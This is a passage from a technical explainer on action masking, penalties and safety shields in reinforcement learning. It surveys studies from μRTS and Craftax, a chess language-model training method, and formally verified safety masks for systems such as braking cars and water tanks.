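In a follow-up, *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the complete game, including combat, on a 16×16 map for 300 million steps. Masking only the action type had little effect, while masking every component of the action improved performance considerably. This is because a mask over action types still permits invalid actions. If a worker has a resource to its north, for example, the mask allows "harvest" in all four directions, three of which are invalid. The best agent,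 which also used several other techniques, won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 existing programs after about 63 hours of training on one machine. The study compared masks with no masks and did not test penalties.

Even a partial mask can help greatly in some tasks. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four small StarCraft II scenarios with and without a mask over commands. Without the mask, choosing an unavailable command did nothing. The mask was crucial for producing soldiers and helped substantially with building an economy, but it made no difference in collecting crystals or fighting a small group of enemies.

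The difference probably comes from how many commands each task requires. The agent has to build workers, gather resources and put up two kinds of building before it can produce soldiers, and each step needs a command that is available only at certain moments. Collecting crystals only requires selecting two soldiers and moving them.

### The case for penalties

A penalty requires less information than a mask, because the program only has to detect that the action the agent tried has failed, rather than work out in advance which of all the possible actions are valid. In the building-design problem that Reboul and colleagues describe, checking a single action may take extensive simulation, so this difference could determine which method is practical.

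A penalized agent also learns which actions are valid, and it can use that knowledge where no mask is available. A masked agent has little reason to learn this, and Huang and Ontañón's masked agents scored lower when they acted without the mask. Huang and colleagues count the mask as one of three kinds of human knowledge built into their agents, the other two being the reward function and the human-designed opponents. A researcher who wants to know what an agent can learn unaided may prefer to leave the mask out.

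If the designer mistakenly treats a good action as bad, the agent can still discover it under a penalty but not under a mask.

When the list of actions is short, a penalty may be enough. On the 4×4 map, a penalty of −0.01 led to the same return of 40 as the mask, though reaching it took 14% of training instead of 9%. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. At −0.1 the average return was 30, consistent with three successful runs and one complete failure, and at −1 the agents earned nothing. A designer usually has to find the right size by trial and error, and it may change with the task. Zabounidis and colleagues found that training without a mask can also make a valid action less likely in states the agent has not yet visited.

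In most games, a mask is a better choice than a penalty because computing the exact mask takes almost no extra computation. Penalties make more sense when determining validity in advance takes a lot of computation and mistakes during training do no harm.

### A mask written into the prompt

*VAM* (verbalized action masking), a study of chess-playing language models, combines a mask with a penalty. The mask is written in the prompt, which gives the model the position, all the legal moves and a second list of the moves it may choose. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with one move. If a program finds that the move is illegal, badly formatted or missing from the second list, the model gets a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. Otherwise, its reward is a score between 0 and 1 from the chess engine Stockfish, equal to the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw.

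This mask is mainly meant to make the model try different moves. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples eight answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers name the same move, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which move is better.

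The researchers therefore shorten the list of allowed moves after each unsuccessful round. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and the model's eight answers include three different moves but not the one Stockfish rates highest. The program removes those three and prompts the model again with the remaining 27. The search ends after four rounds or as soon as the model gives the best move, so that move is never removed from the list. The models needed this help, since when the researchers sampled answers from the original models to build a supervised training set, the smaller model gave the correct move in 5.7% of its answers and the larger one in 8.9%.

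The study trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 separate chess puzzles. With the same number of sampled answers, models trained with the shrinking list solved more puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO. The smaller model trained with the list also outperformed the larger model trained without it.

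The models trained with the shrinking list also did better in complete games against a weak setting of Stockfish. At both sizes, they had a lower average centipawn loss, which is how much each move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. For these games, they had trained on positions from their own play against the engine. This training led to better complete games than training on the fixed set of positions, but worse puzzle results.

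These comparisons support changing the mask during training. They don't show whether a mask written in words works better or worse than one that sets probabilities to zero, because the study didn't test the second kind. The models trained with ordinary GRPO also saw the legal moves and received a penalty for illegal ones. The written mask also avoids the error behind naive masking, because the allowed list is part of the model's input, so sampling and the update automatically use the same probabilities.

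#### Why the mask is hard only in the limit

The model in this design can still write a move that isn't on the list, because the penalty, like any penalty, is a soft constraint. In some tasks, breaking the rule earns more reward than obeying it even after a finite penalty is subtracted, so the penalty amounts to a hard mask only as it grows toward infinity.

In the chess study, even a small penalty makes an illegal move worse than any legal one, because every legal move earns between 0 and 1 and the penalty is a negative reward. A trained model can still make illegal moves occasionally, so in complete games the researchers' test program gives it up to three attempts to produce a legal move before declaring the game lost.

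A huge penalty wouldn't solve this problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. If one of the eight answers breaks the rule, its advantage can never fall below about −2.65, and as the penalty grows, the differences between the other seven answers' advantages almost disappear. With a penalty of 1,000, a move worth 0.9 and a move worth 0.1 would receive advantages only about 0.002 apart, so the model would learn almost nothing from that group about which legal moves are good.

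## What an agent learns with and without a mask

The unmasked agents in μRTS failed largely because they rarely found a reward. Zabounidis and colleagues identified a second problem with unmasked training, which they call valid action suppression. As an agent learns to avoid an action in states where the action is invalid, it also becomes less likely to choose that action in states where the action is valid, including states the agent has never seen.

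### How training suppresses a valid action

Suppose an agent is exploring a dungeon corridor with a staircase at the far end, and its "descend" action does nothing except on the staircase. Early in training, the agent wanders around the near end, where every attempt to descend wastes a turn, so training lowers the logit of "descend" there. But the network uses the same parameters in every state, and its input at the staircase is similar to its input elsewhere in the corridor, so the logit falls at the staircase too. When the agent reaches the staircase, it rarely tries "descend", the only action that would take it further. This can happen even if failed attempts carry no penalty, because wasting a turn is enough to make an action worse than its alternatives.

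The mathematical analysis uses a simplified network that represents each state s by a fixed list of numbers φ(s), called features, and gives each action a its own list of weights w_a. The logit of action a is the dot product φ(s)·w_a. Suppose the corridor has features (1, 0) and the staircase has features (0.8, 0.6). An update that lowers the "descend" logit by 1 in the corridor subtracts 1 from the action's first weight, which also lowers the logit at the staircase by 0.8.

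The theorem concerns an action a that is valid in some state s* the agent hasn't visited. It has two conditions:

- The action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and worse there than the best valid action.
- The features of s* resemble those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)] is positive at every update.

In the second condition, E is the average over the states the agent visits, and c(s) is the probability of the action in state s multiplied by the size of its negative advantage. If all actions start out equally likely, then

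π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

where π_T(a|s*) is the probability of the action at s* after T updates, and n is the number of actions. K_T is the total amount by which those updates have lowered the action's logit at s*. Each update contributes the dot product in the second condition, multiplied by the learning rate. The n appears because softmax updates raise the other logits by as much as they lower this one, so the denominator of the softmax never falls below its starting value.

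With 43 actions, the starting probability is 1/43, or about 0.023. A K_T of about 5.4 is enough to bring it down to 0.0001.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe this decay as exponential in the number of updates, but that holds only if each update contributes about as much as the last. The factor c(s) includes the action's current probability in the visited states, so the downward push weakens as the action becomes rare in those states. The proof also treats the features as fixed, whereas a deep network's features change as it learns.

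A correct mask prevents the problem. The agent never tries to descend in the corridor, so no update lowers the descend action's logit for wasting a turn.

#### Why the entropy bonus doesn't prevent it

PPO's entropy bonus might seem to solve the problem. It does imply a floor below which the probability should not fall:

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor is e^(−10,000), which is too small to offer any protection. Raising the floor to 0.0001 would require a β of about 11, more than a thousand times larger. The bonus for acting randomly would then far exceed any reward the agent could earn in the game.

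This floor is a worst case because it assumes that the action's disadvantage equals all the reward an agent could ever collect. Real differences are usually much smaller, so the bonus may start to help sooner. But it still acts directly only in states the agent visits, and the agent hasn't visited the staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore call the bonus "reactive rather than preventive".

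### Suppression and recovery in Craftax and MiniHack

The researchers tested the theory in two games. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid at any moment. To descend, the agent must stand on a staircase and have killed at least eight monsters on that floor. The second game was a five-room MiniHack dungeon with 11 actions, where the agent must open doors to get through. The researchers trained agents with and without masks, using PPO and four random seeds per setup.

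In Craftax, the unmasked agents' probability of descending, when they could, fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames (game steps) and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In MiniHack, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

However, the unmasked agents largely recovered. After a billion frames of Craftax, agents with the strongest network type, PPO-Hybrid, averaged a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, a difference of about 4%. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game, the same network did slightly better without a mask (19.2 against 18.9).

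Recovery is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the period before the agent reaches the state in question. An action with a probability of 0.0001 still comes up about once in 10,000 opportunities on average, and training used 1,024 copies of the game in parallel. When descending starts to increase the agent's reward, training raises its probability again.

Suppression therefore mainly slowed these agents down. In the MiniHack dungeon, PPO-Hybrid reached a perfect score after 84% of training without a mask and 63% with one. The harm could be much greater for a physical robot, which can't practice in a thousand copies of the world and may never get enough opportunities to recover.

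### What happens when the mask is removed

Masking has a cost of its own, which is that the agent gets no direct signal about what makes an action valid.

Zabounidis and colleagues looked for this gap inside the networks by comparing internal activity in states where an action was valid with activity in states where it was not. In masked agents, the correlation was about 0.8 to 1, so the network barely distinguished the two kinds of state. In unmasked agents, it was about 0.3 for "descend". Early in training, the masked network also gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid because there were no stairs, so without the mask the agent would often try it anyway.

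Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in μRTS, then switched it off to test what they could do without it. With the mask, these agents had reached a return of 40 on every map.

| Map | Return without the mask | Invalid unit choices per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 151 |

On the largest map, the agents still chose one of their own units in about 49 of 200 steps, far more often than by chance. They had evidently learned something about where their units were, though not necessarily the rule. The base never moves and the worker travels between a few squares, so favoring those squares would work fairly well. Because the mask covered only the choice of units, the agents had already learned to choose commands and directions without a mask.

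Even this partial success may not be reliable. Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on the same four maps with twice as much training. When the mask was removed, agents trained with standard masking worked only slightly on the smallest map and earned nothing on the others. Masked training improves only how the policy behaves with the mask, so the network's performance without it can vary between experiments.

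#### How to read the collapse in Craftax

The masked Craftax agents did even worse without ground-truth masks. Their return fell to −0.9 with all three types of network. The game deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing would get the same score. In the MiniHack dungeon, the masked agents' return fell from 0.9–1 to 0.1–0.3. Zabounidis and colleagues concluded that the agents had not learned when an action was appropriate.

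These scores may not measure that, because the paper lists them under "predicted masks". A predicted mask comes from a classifier that learns which actions are valid, and the masked-only agents never trained one. The paper's appendix attributes their collapse to the missing classifier.

That description fits two different tests. If the agents ran with no mask, the scores show how badly their networks choose actions alone. If they ran with an untrained classifier, it would have blocked and allowed actions more or less at random, and even an agent that knew the rules perfectly could fail because the mask blocked an action it needed. The unmasked agents had no classifier either, and their scores are identical with true and predicted masks. This suggests that agents without a classifier ran without a mask, but it doesn't prove it. The μRTS tests are therefore clearer evidence of what an agent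 trained with a mask can do without one, and their results range from partial success to almost complete failure.

### Training with a mask for use without one

A designer may have a mask during training but not afterwards. For example, a simulator can supply ground-truth masks that a physical robot cannot compute. Hou and colleagues compared three training methods for this situation. All three draw actions from the masked policy but differ in which policy the update is meant to improve.

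The standard method improves the masked policy. The second is an off-policy method meant to improve the unmasked policy. It weights each action by the ratio of its unmasked probability to its masked probability. The paper defends the third method, naive masking, as a way to improve both policies at once.

The defense relies on a proof that the naive gradient equals the correct masked gradient plus a term that changes the total probability of invalid actions. The strength of that term is the advantage divided by the total probability of the valid actions, so the term lowers the probability of invalid actions when the advantage is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative. Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on sign in language models. An agent therefore can't reliably learn which actions to avoid from naive masking.

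Naive masking worked well in this experiment, however. The naively trained agents kept a return of roughly 30 after the mask was removed, and the off-policy agents did better still. With the mask in place, both methods averaged almost 40, compared with 34 for the standard method, although the standard agents learned the task fastest. Hou and colleagues recommend the off-policy method for most tasks and naive masking for more complex ones. These results come from a single harvesting task with only positive rewards, which is a narrow basis for general advice.

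The success of the off-policy method is surprising, because weighting can't make up for having no samples of blocked actions. PPO's limit on the probability ratio may partly explain it. When invalid actions hold much of the unmasked probability, the ratio for every valid action starts well below 0.8. PPO then doesn't update on valid actions that turned out worse than expected, but it still raises the probability of those that turned out better, which takes probability away from the invalid actions.

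#### Teaching the network to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose a more direct solution, called feasibility classification. For each action, they add a small classifier to the network that estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the ground-truth mask still restricts the agent's choices, and it also supplies the correct answers for the classifiers. Because the classifiers share most of the network with the policy, training them also changes how the network represents each state. After training, the program can allow every action whose estimated probability is above 0.5.

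Not all classification errors matter equally. If the agent would never choose an action anyway, a mistake about its validity changes nothing. The researchers therefore weight each action's error by

w_a(s) = π(a|s) · |log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s)|

where π_true is the policy under the true mask and π_pred is the policy under the predicted one. The formula comes from the KL divergence between the two policies. If the classifier wrongly blocks an action that the agent would choose half the time, the error counts more than 500 times as much as wrongly blocking one it would choose once in a thousand times. For these calculations, the program gives blocked actions a logit of −20 instead of minus infinity, which keeps the logarithms finite.

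The table shows the average return in Craftax for the three types of network.

| Network | No mask | Mask only | Mask and classifier, true masks | Mask and classifier, predicted masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-MLP | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| PPO-RNN | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| PPO-Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With the classifier, the agents could run without ground-truth masks with little or no loss in performance compared with unmasked training. The weighting was important, since a version that focused on difficult cases but ignored the policy scored only 21.2 on PPO-Hybrid with predicted masks. The classifier also raised PPO-Hybrid's return with true masks from 45.6 to 48.8, but this benefit is less certain because the other two networks showed no such gain.

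With predicted masks, PPO-Hybrid did about as well as an agent that never had a mask (43.2 against 43.9). The reasons to use the method are that it avoids suppression during training and produces a list of predicted valid actions that people can inspect and correct.

The classifiers were about 99% accurate, but with 43 judgments per step, they still made about one error every two or three steps. Most of those errors probably concerned actions the agent wouldn't choose, or the returns would have been much lower. For a safety mask, the weighting of errors would also need to reflect how much harm each could do, because an action the agent rarely chooses can still cause a serious accident.

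### When the mask supplies all the caution

In these games, an invalid action usually wastes a turn, but removing a mask that blocks dangerous actions can do real damage, which two studies have measured. Both use a shield, a component that enforces a safety rule while the agent runs. In both studies, the shield blocks actions before the agent chooses.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision in the near future and blocked the corridors that were too dangerous. In one experiment, the reward encouraged the agent to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked, so they could learn about a danger without experiencing it. The table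 shows wins in 1,000 games.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents played about equally well, so testing them only that way would not have shown how much they depended on it. Without the shield, the agent that had always trained with one won 172 fewer games than the agent that had never had one, which had crashed during training and learned from it. Penalties for blocked actions closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

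In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could learn to do without a shield, which they implemented as an action mask. They used six grid-world tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. After 1,000 training episodes with the mask, they either switched it off at once or applied it with a gradually falling probability. In both cases, the agent kept learning and received negative rewards for actions the shield would have blocked.

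In 5,000 episodes after training, agents that had never had a shield broke the safety rule an average of 1,023 times. Agents whose shield had been suddenly switched off broke it 502 times, and those whose shield had been phased out broke it 5 times. Agents that kept the shield never broke it.

Here, even agents that lost their shield suddenly were safer than those that had never had one, the opposite of the Snake result. This is probably because these agents kept learning after they lost the shield, while the Snake agents did not. The grid-world tasks also gave rewards so rarely that agents without a shield often learned little, whereas the unshielded Snake agent became a strong player.

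Phasing out a mask works only if some mistakes are acceptable, and agents whose masks were phased out had 27 violations during training. The reward must also penalize dangerous actions. If a robot loses no reward for hitting someone, gradually removing its mask will not teach it to avoid hitting people.

The alternative is to accept the agent's dependence and keep the protection in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) takes this view of safety filters, which correct an action after the agent proposes it. An agent trained with a filter may perform badly without it, but this doesn't matter if the filter is always there. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as essential to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent learns strategies that rarely need correction.

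Keeping a mask in place doesn't protect the agent from errors in the mask. If a mask blocks a dangerous action throughout training and then allows it by mistake, the action's logit may be higher than those of the safe alternatives, and the agent could take it at the first opportunity. A single error would be less likely to cause an accident if the agent had also learned to avoid the action, through penalties or a gradual phase-out of the mask.

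## When a mask can guarantee safety

An agent that relies on its mask for safety needs one that never allows a dangerous action. For some systems, engineers can prove that the mask meets this standard. The proof holds whether or not the agent has been trained, but it depends on several assumptions about the world.

### Safe and verified-safe actions

Krasowski and colleagues write the safety check as a function:

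φ(s, a) = 1 if the program has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise

A program can use φ directly as the mask. The actions with a value of 1 make up the verified-safe set, A_φ(s). If A_safe(s) is the set of all safe actions in that state and A is the set of all actions, then

A_φ(s) ⊆ A_safe(s) ⊆ A

The left half of the formula holds only if the checking procedure is sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe action. A value of 0 means only that the procedure couldn't verify the action, which may still be safe. But if the procedure rejects so many actions that the agent can choose from only one or two, the agent has almost nothing to learn.

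### A braking example

The car is again traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle. The agent now chooses once a second whether to brake at 5 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². An action is safe if the car can still stop before the obstacle by braking from the next second onward. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 meters.

| Action for the next second | Distance covered | Speed afterward | Distance needed to stop from there | Total |
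|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m |
| Accelerate | 21 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |

If the obstacle is 65 meters away, the mask blocks accelerating and allows the other two actions. At 50 meters, it allows only braking. At 35 meters, it allows no action, because the car will hit the obstacle whatever the agent does.

The example also shows how a safe action can fail verification. Suppose the engineers assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s² because the road might be wet, but the road is dry and the deceleration is actually 8 m/s². Holding speed then needs only 45 meters, so it is safe at 50 meters, but the mask still blocks it.

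### Why the guarantee lasts

The spare distance is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 65 meters from the obstacle, the car has 25 meters to spare. Braking leaves the spare distance unchanged, because the stopping distance shrinks by as much as the car moves forward. In one second, holding speed uses 20 meters of it and accelerating uses 29.4.

The mask allows an action only if it leaves a spare distance of zero or more. After any allowed action, the car can still brake in time, so braking is also allowed at the next decision. If the agent is at 65 meters and holds its speed, it reaches 45 meters with 5 meters to spare, and the mask then allows only braking.

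The general proof has the same structure. The function φ approves an action only if every state the action might lead to is acceptable and has at least one verified action of its own. Suppose the system starts in a state with a verified action, and the agent can choose only verified actions. Whichever one it picks, the next state is acceptable and again offers a verified action. The same reasoning applies to the state after that, and so on until the episode ends. (The final state only has to be acceptable, since no more actions follow.)

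This is a proof by induction, and it uses no facts about the agent. The conclusion holds even if the agent chooses at random or learned from a badly designed reward.

### How engineers build a safety mask

The definition of φ is circular because whether an action counts as verified depends on whether the next state has a verified action. Engineers have several ways to avoid this circularity.

#### Reachable sets and invariant sets

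One way to guarantee safety is to compute a control-invariant set in advance. This is a set of acceptable states from each of which some action keeps the system inside the set. In the braking example, it consists of all states with a spare distance of zero or more. While the agent runs, the mask only has to check, for each action, that every possible next state lies in the set.

The other way is to predict the reachable states again at each step. The program pairs the action with a specific backup plan, such as full braking, and checks that the plan avoids every forbidden state and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely.

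Both methods require a lot of computation for complicated systems. Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, one way of computing invariant sets, can handle very irregular sets but becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables, according to Krasowski and colleagues. Even a simulated drone that moves only up, down and sideways has six. Other methods scale better by enclosing the reachable states in simple geometric shapes. These shapes usually include some states the system could never reach, so the mask blocks more actions than necessary.

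#### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, so a set of forbidden positions can't express them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). A program then computes a shield from the rules. In one version, called preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, which makes it an action mask.

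Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, which must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, the rules for the water level are

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

The program also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment might do. In the abstraction used here, 1 to 2 liters per second flow in when the valve is open, and 0 to 1 liters per second flow out at all times.

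The program builds a two-player game from the rules and the abstraction. One player controls the valve, and the other chooses any water flow the abstraction permits. The program finds every state from which the valve player can obey the rules forever, whatever flows the other player chooses. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 liters, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100. When the level gets too low, the shield makes the agent open the valve and fill the tank to at least 4 liters, because up to 3 liters can drain away during the three seconds after the valve closes. The program derived these limits by looking ahead, since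 none of them appears in the rules.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterward. The main drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method works only if a small abstraction captures everything relevant to safety.

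#### Theorem proving

A water tank can be described with a few hundred states, but a moving car has continuous speeds and positions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe such a system with differential equations for its motion and a short program that lists the control choices available in each situation. They then use a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that no sequence of those choices can break the safety rule.

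The software turns the proof into two checks that run alongside the agent. The controller monitor, which serves as the mask, tests whether the proof covers an action in the current state. The model monitor compares the state before and after each action to test whether the system moved as the equations predict.

In the proof for a car approaching an obstacle, the key condition is that the distance to the obstacle stays greater than v²/(2B), where B is the braking force. This is the spare-distance rule from the braking example, with B replacing the specific braking value used there.

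#### Risk thresholds

The methods so far block any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a forbidden state. In a world with random events, this can block nearly everything, so some shields accept a small risk. They calculate the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · V_min(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and V_min is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold.

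In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a software toolkit that builds shields of this kind. It computes the risks once before training, then at every step supplies a Boolean mask that standard masked PPO can use. They tested it on two small grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs.

In the first grid world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping sideways. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training but had "a small number of safety violations". The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In the other grid world, the agent had to avoid an adversary. The threshold was 0, assuming the worst the adversary could do, and the shielded agent consistently avoided capture.

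The violations near the lava are consistent with a working shield, because a threshold above zero permits some risk. With a threshold of 0.01, the total risk can exceed 1%, because the calculation assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, while the shield lets it take another small risk at the next step. An agent that takes a fresh 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of a violation.

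*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar shield, which limits how much risk each action may add, on a simulated power-management task. A reward-seeking agent broke the safety rule with a probability of 0.479 both with and without the shield, although the target was as low as 0.01.

They also prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a dangerous one that is certain to cause an accident, and the overall risk may be at most 0.5. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both does not. The shield's decision can depend only on the room the agent has entered, not on what the agent would have done in the other. Allowing the dangerous action in both rooms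 is therefore unsafe, while blocking it in either room interferes with an agent that takes it only there and is within the limit. A shield that permits no risk avoids this conflict and can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

Heck and colleagues instead build shields that keep the total risk within the limit but block some actions unnecessarily. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it begins allowing the choices it had blocked, as long as the worst combined risk stays within the limit. On a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, this shield allowed 54% of a reward-seeking agent's choices, compared with 21% for a zero-risk shield, and the measured risk was 0.16. These shields need a record of what happened earlier in the episode. A mask that depends only on the current state often must block considerably more actions to give the same guarantee.

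### Can a masked agent act unsafely?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes shielding as a method that "ensures provable safety". For a mask that permits no risk, the argument has five premises:

1. The specification covers everything that matters for safety.
2. The model covers everything the real system might do.
3. The program reads the current state correctly.
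4. At least one allowed action always exists.
5. The system carries out the action the agent chose.

If all five premises are true, a masked agent that starts in a verified state cannot act unsafely. The premise about reading the state depends on sensors and perception software, which raise their own problems. The other four premises can also be challenged.

#### Does the specification cover everything that matters?

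A mask enforces only the rules someone wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues list rules a shield could enforce on an automated car, such as staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit. A car could follow all three and still hit a pedestrian. Training can make such gaps more dangerous, because if a harmful action earns a high reward and no rule forbids it, the agent will learn to take it.

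Defenders of shields can reply that a short list of explicit rules is much easier to inspect than a neural network with millions of parameters. Engineers can also add a missing rule and recompute the shield without redesigning the reward. This makes gaps easier to find and fix, but a proof can't show that the list is complete, because it starts from that list.

#### Does the model cover the real system?

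Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that verification gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model" and that even the best models are incomplete. Suppose the brakes in the example slow the car at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 65 meters, the mask allows the agent to hold its speed, which leaves 45 meters, but with the weaker brakes the car needs 50 to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 6 meters per second, even though the agent took only allowed actions and braked as soon as the mask required it.

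One response is to make the model pessimistic, so that the range of behavior it allows includes everything the real system does, even if the model isn't exact. Engineers can check this against recordings of the real system, which is called conformance checking. However, recordings can't include events that haven't happened yet, and if a disturbance such as wind has no known upper limit, a hard guarantee is generally impossible. Pessimism also makes the mask more restrictive. If engineers assume the brakes provide only 2 m/s² of deceleration, braking has to start 100 meters from the obstacle.

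Another response is to monitor for signs that the model is wrong, as Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method does. The monitor can detect an error only after the system has moved in an unexpected way, which may be too late. Once it detects an error, the mask allows every action, because the list of verified actions came from the model that has just failed, and an unverified action may be better. The agent can also receive a reward for returning to conditions that the model describes correctly.

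Alshiekh and colleagues' shield similarly stops blocking actions after any event that its abstraction rules out, because the game used to build the shield counts such an event as a win for the player choosing the actions. Designers who want full braking in this situation have to add it themselves.

A stronger response is to prepare several models and discard any that the system's observed motion contradicts. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer's mask allows an action only if it is safe under every remaining model. If one of the original models is accurate, observations never contradict it, so it remains and every action the agent takes is safe under it.

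In the braking example, the program might start with one model for wet roads and one for dry roads. At 50 meters, it would block the "hold speed" action until it had ruled out the wet-road model. The agent can help rule out a model sooner by choosing safe actions for which the two models predict different results.

The researchers tested this on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its controls. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method with several models had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The guarantee still requires one of the candidate models to be right, which is a weaker assumption than having a single correct model.

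#### Does an allowed action always exist?

If the model is correct and the system starts in a verified state, the induction shows that the mask always allows at least one action. But the mask can be empty if a car starts outside the verified states, or if a truck drops its load 35 meters ahead, violating the model's assumption that obstacles don't suddenly appear. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 theorem assumes that an allowed action is always available. This is a substantial assumption when there are several models, because an action that is safe under one may be unsafe under another.

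A mask that uses a risk threshold can end up blocking every action, even when the model is perfect. An action's risk is an average over what might happen next, so a low average can include a small chance of landing in a state where every action exceeds the threshold. For example, a robot might slip and end up at the edge of the lava.

Designers can test for empty masks before deployment. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks whether a shield is "realizable", meaning that it can produce a safe action in every state. The method also works for rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on going in circles. If the check fails, the designer knows that the rules conflict somewhere and can change them.

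A fallback action can cover the remaining cases, but whether it preserves the guarantee depends on why the program needs it. Suppose that at 65 meters the agent held its speed because the program had verified the plan "hold for one second, then brake". If the next safety check takes too long to compute, the car can still brake safely, because braking is the rest of the verified plan.

At 35 meters, by contrast, full braking only reduces the damage. The car hits the obstacle at about 7 meters per second instead of 20. Similarly, when no action meets its threshold, TempestPy allows the actions with the least risk. These fallbacks are sensible, but the system is no longer provably safe when it uses them.

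Other people also make safety harder to guarantee. A car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind and may have no action that would prevent this. If the model included every possible mistake by other drivers, hardly any action on a busy road would pass the safety check. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the specification to "legal safety", which excludes unavoidable harm that others cause.

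This keeps the mask from being empty, but it changes what the proof establishes. If the other premises hold, a legally safe car won't cause a collision, but its passengers can still be hurt in one. The designer also has to decide which of other people's mistakes the car should be ready for. A child running into the road may be breaking a traffic rule, but most people would expect a careful driver to slow down near a school.

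#### Does the system carry out the chosen action?

The mask restricts what the agent can choose, but the machine may not carry out that choice exactly. If the brakes take half a second to respond, a car moving at 20 meters per second travels another 10 meters before it starts to slow down. Holding speed then requires 70 meters instead of 60, so a mask that ignored the delay would wrongly allow the car to hold speed at 65 meters.

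Engineers can include known imperfections in the model. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method can add an error term to the equations of motion and adjust the controller and the safety proof to match. TempestPy's test environments include "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat unintentionally, and the shield can account for this risk. For example, if the car in the braking example might hold its speed for two seconds instead of one, a zero-risk mask has to require 80 meters before allowing that action.

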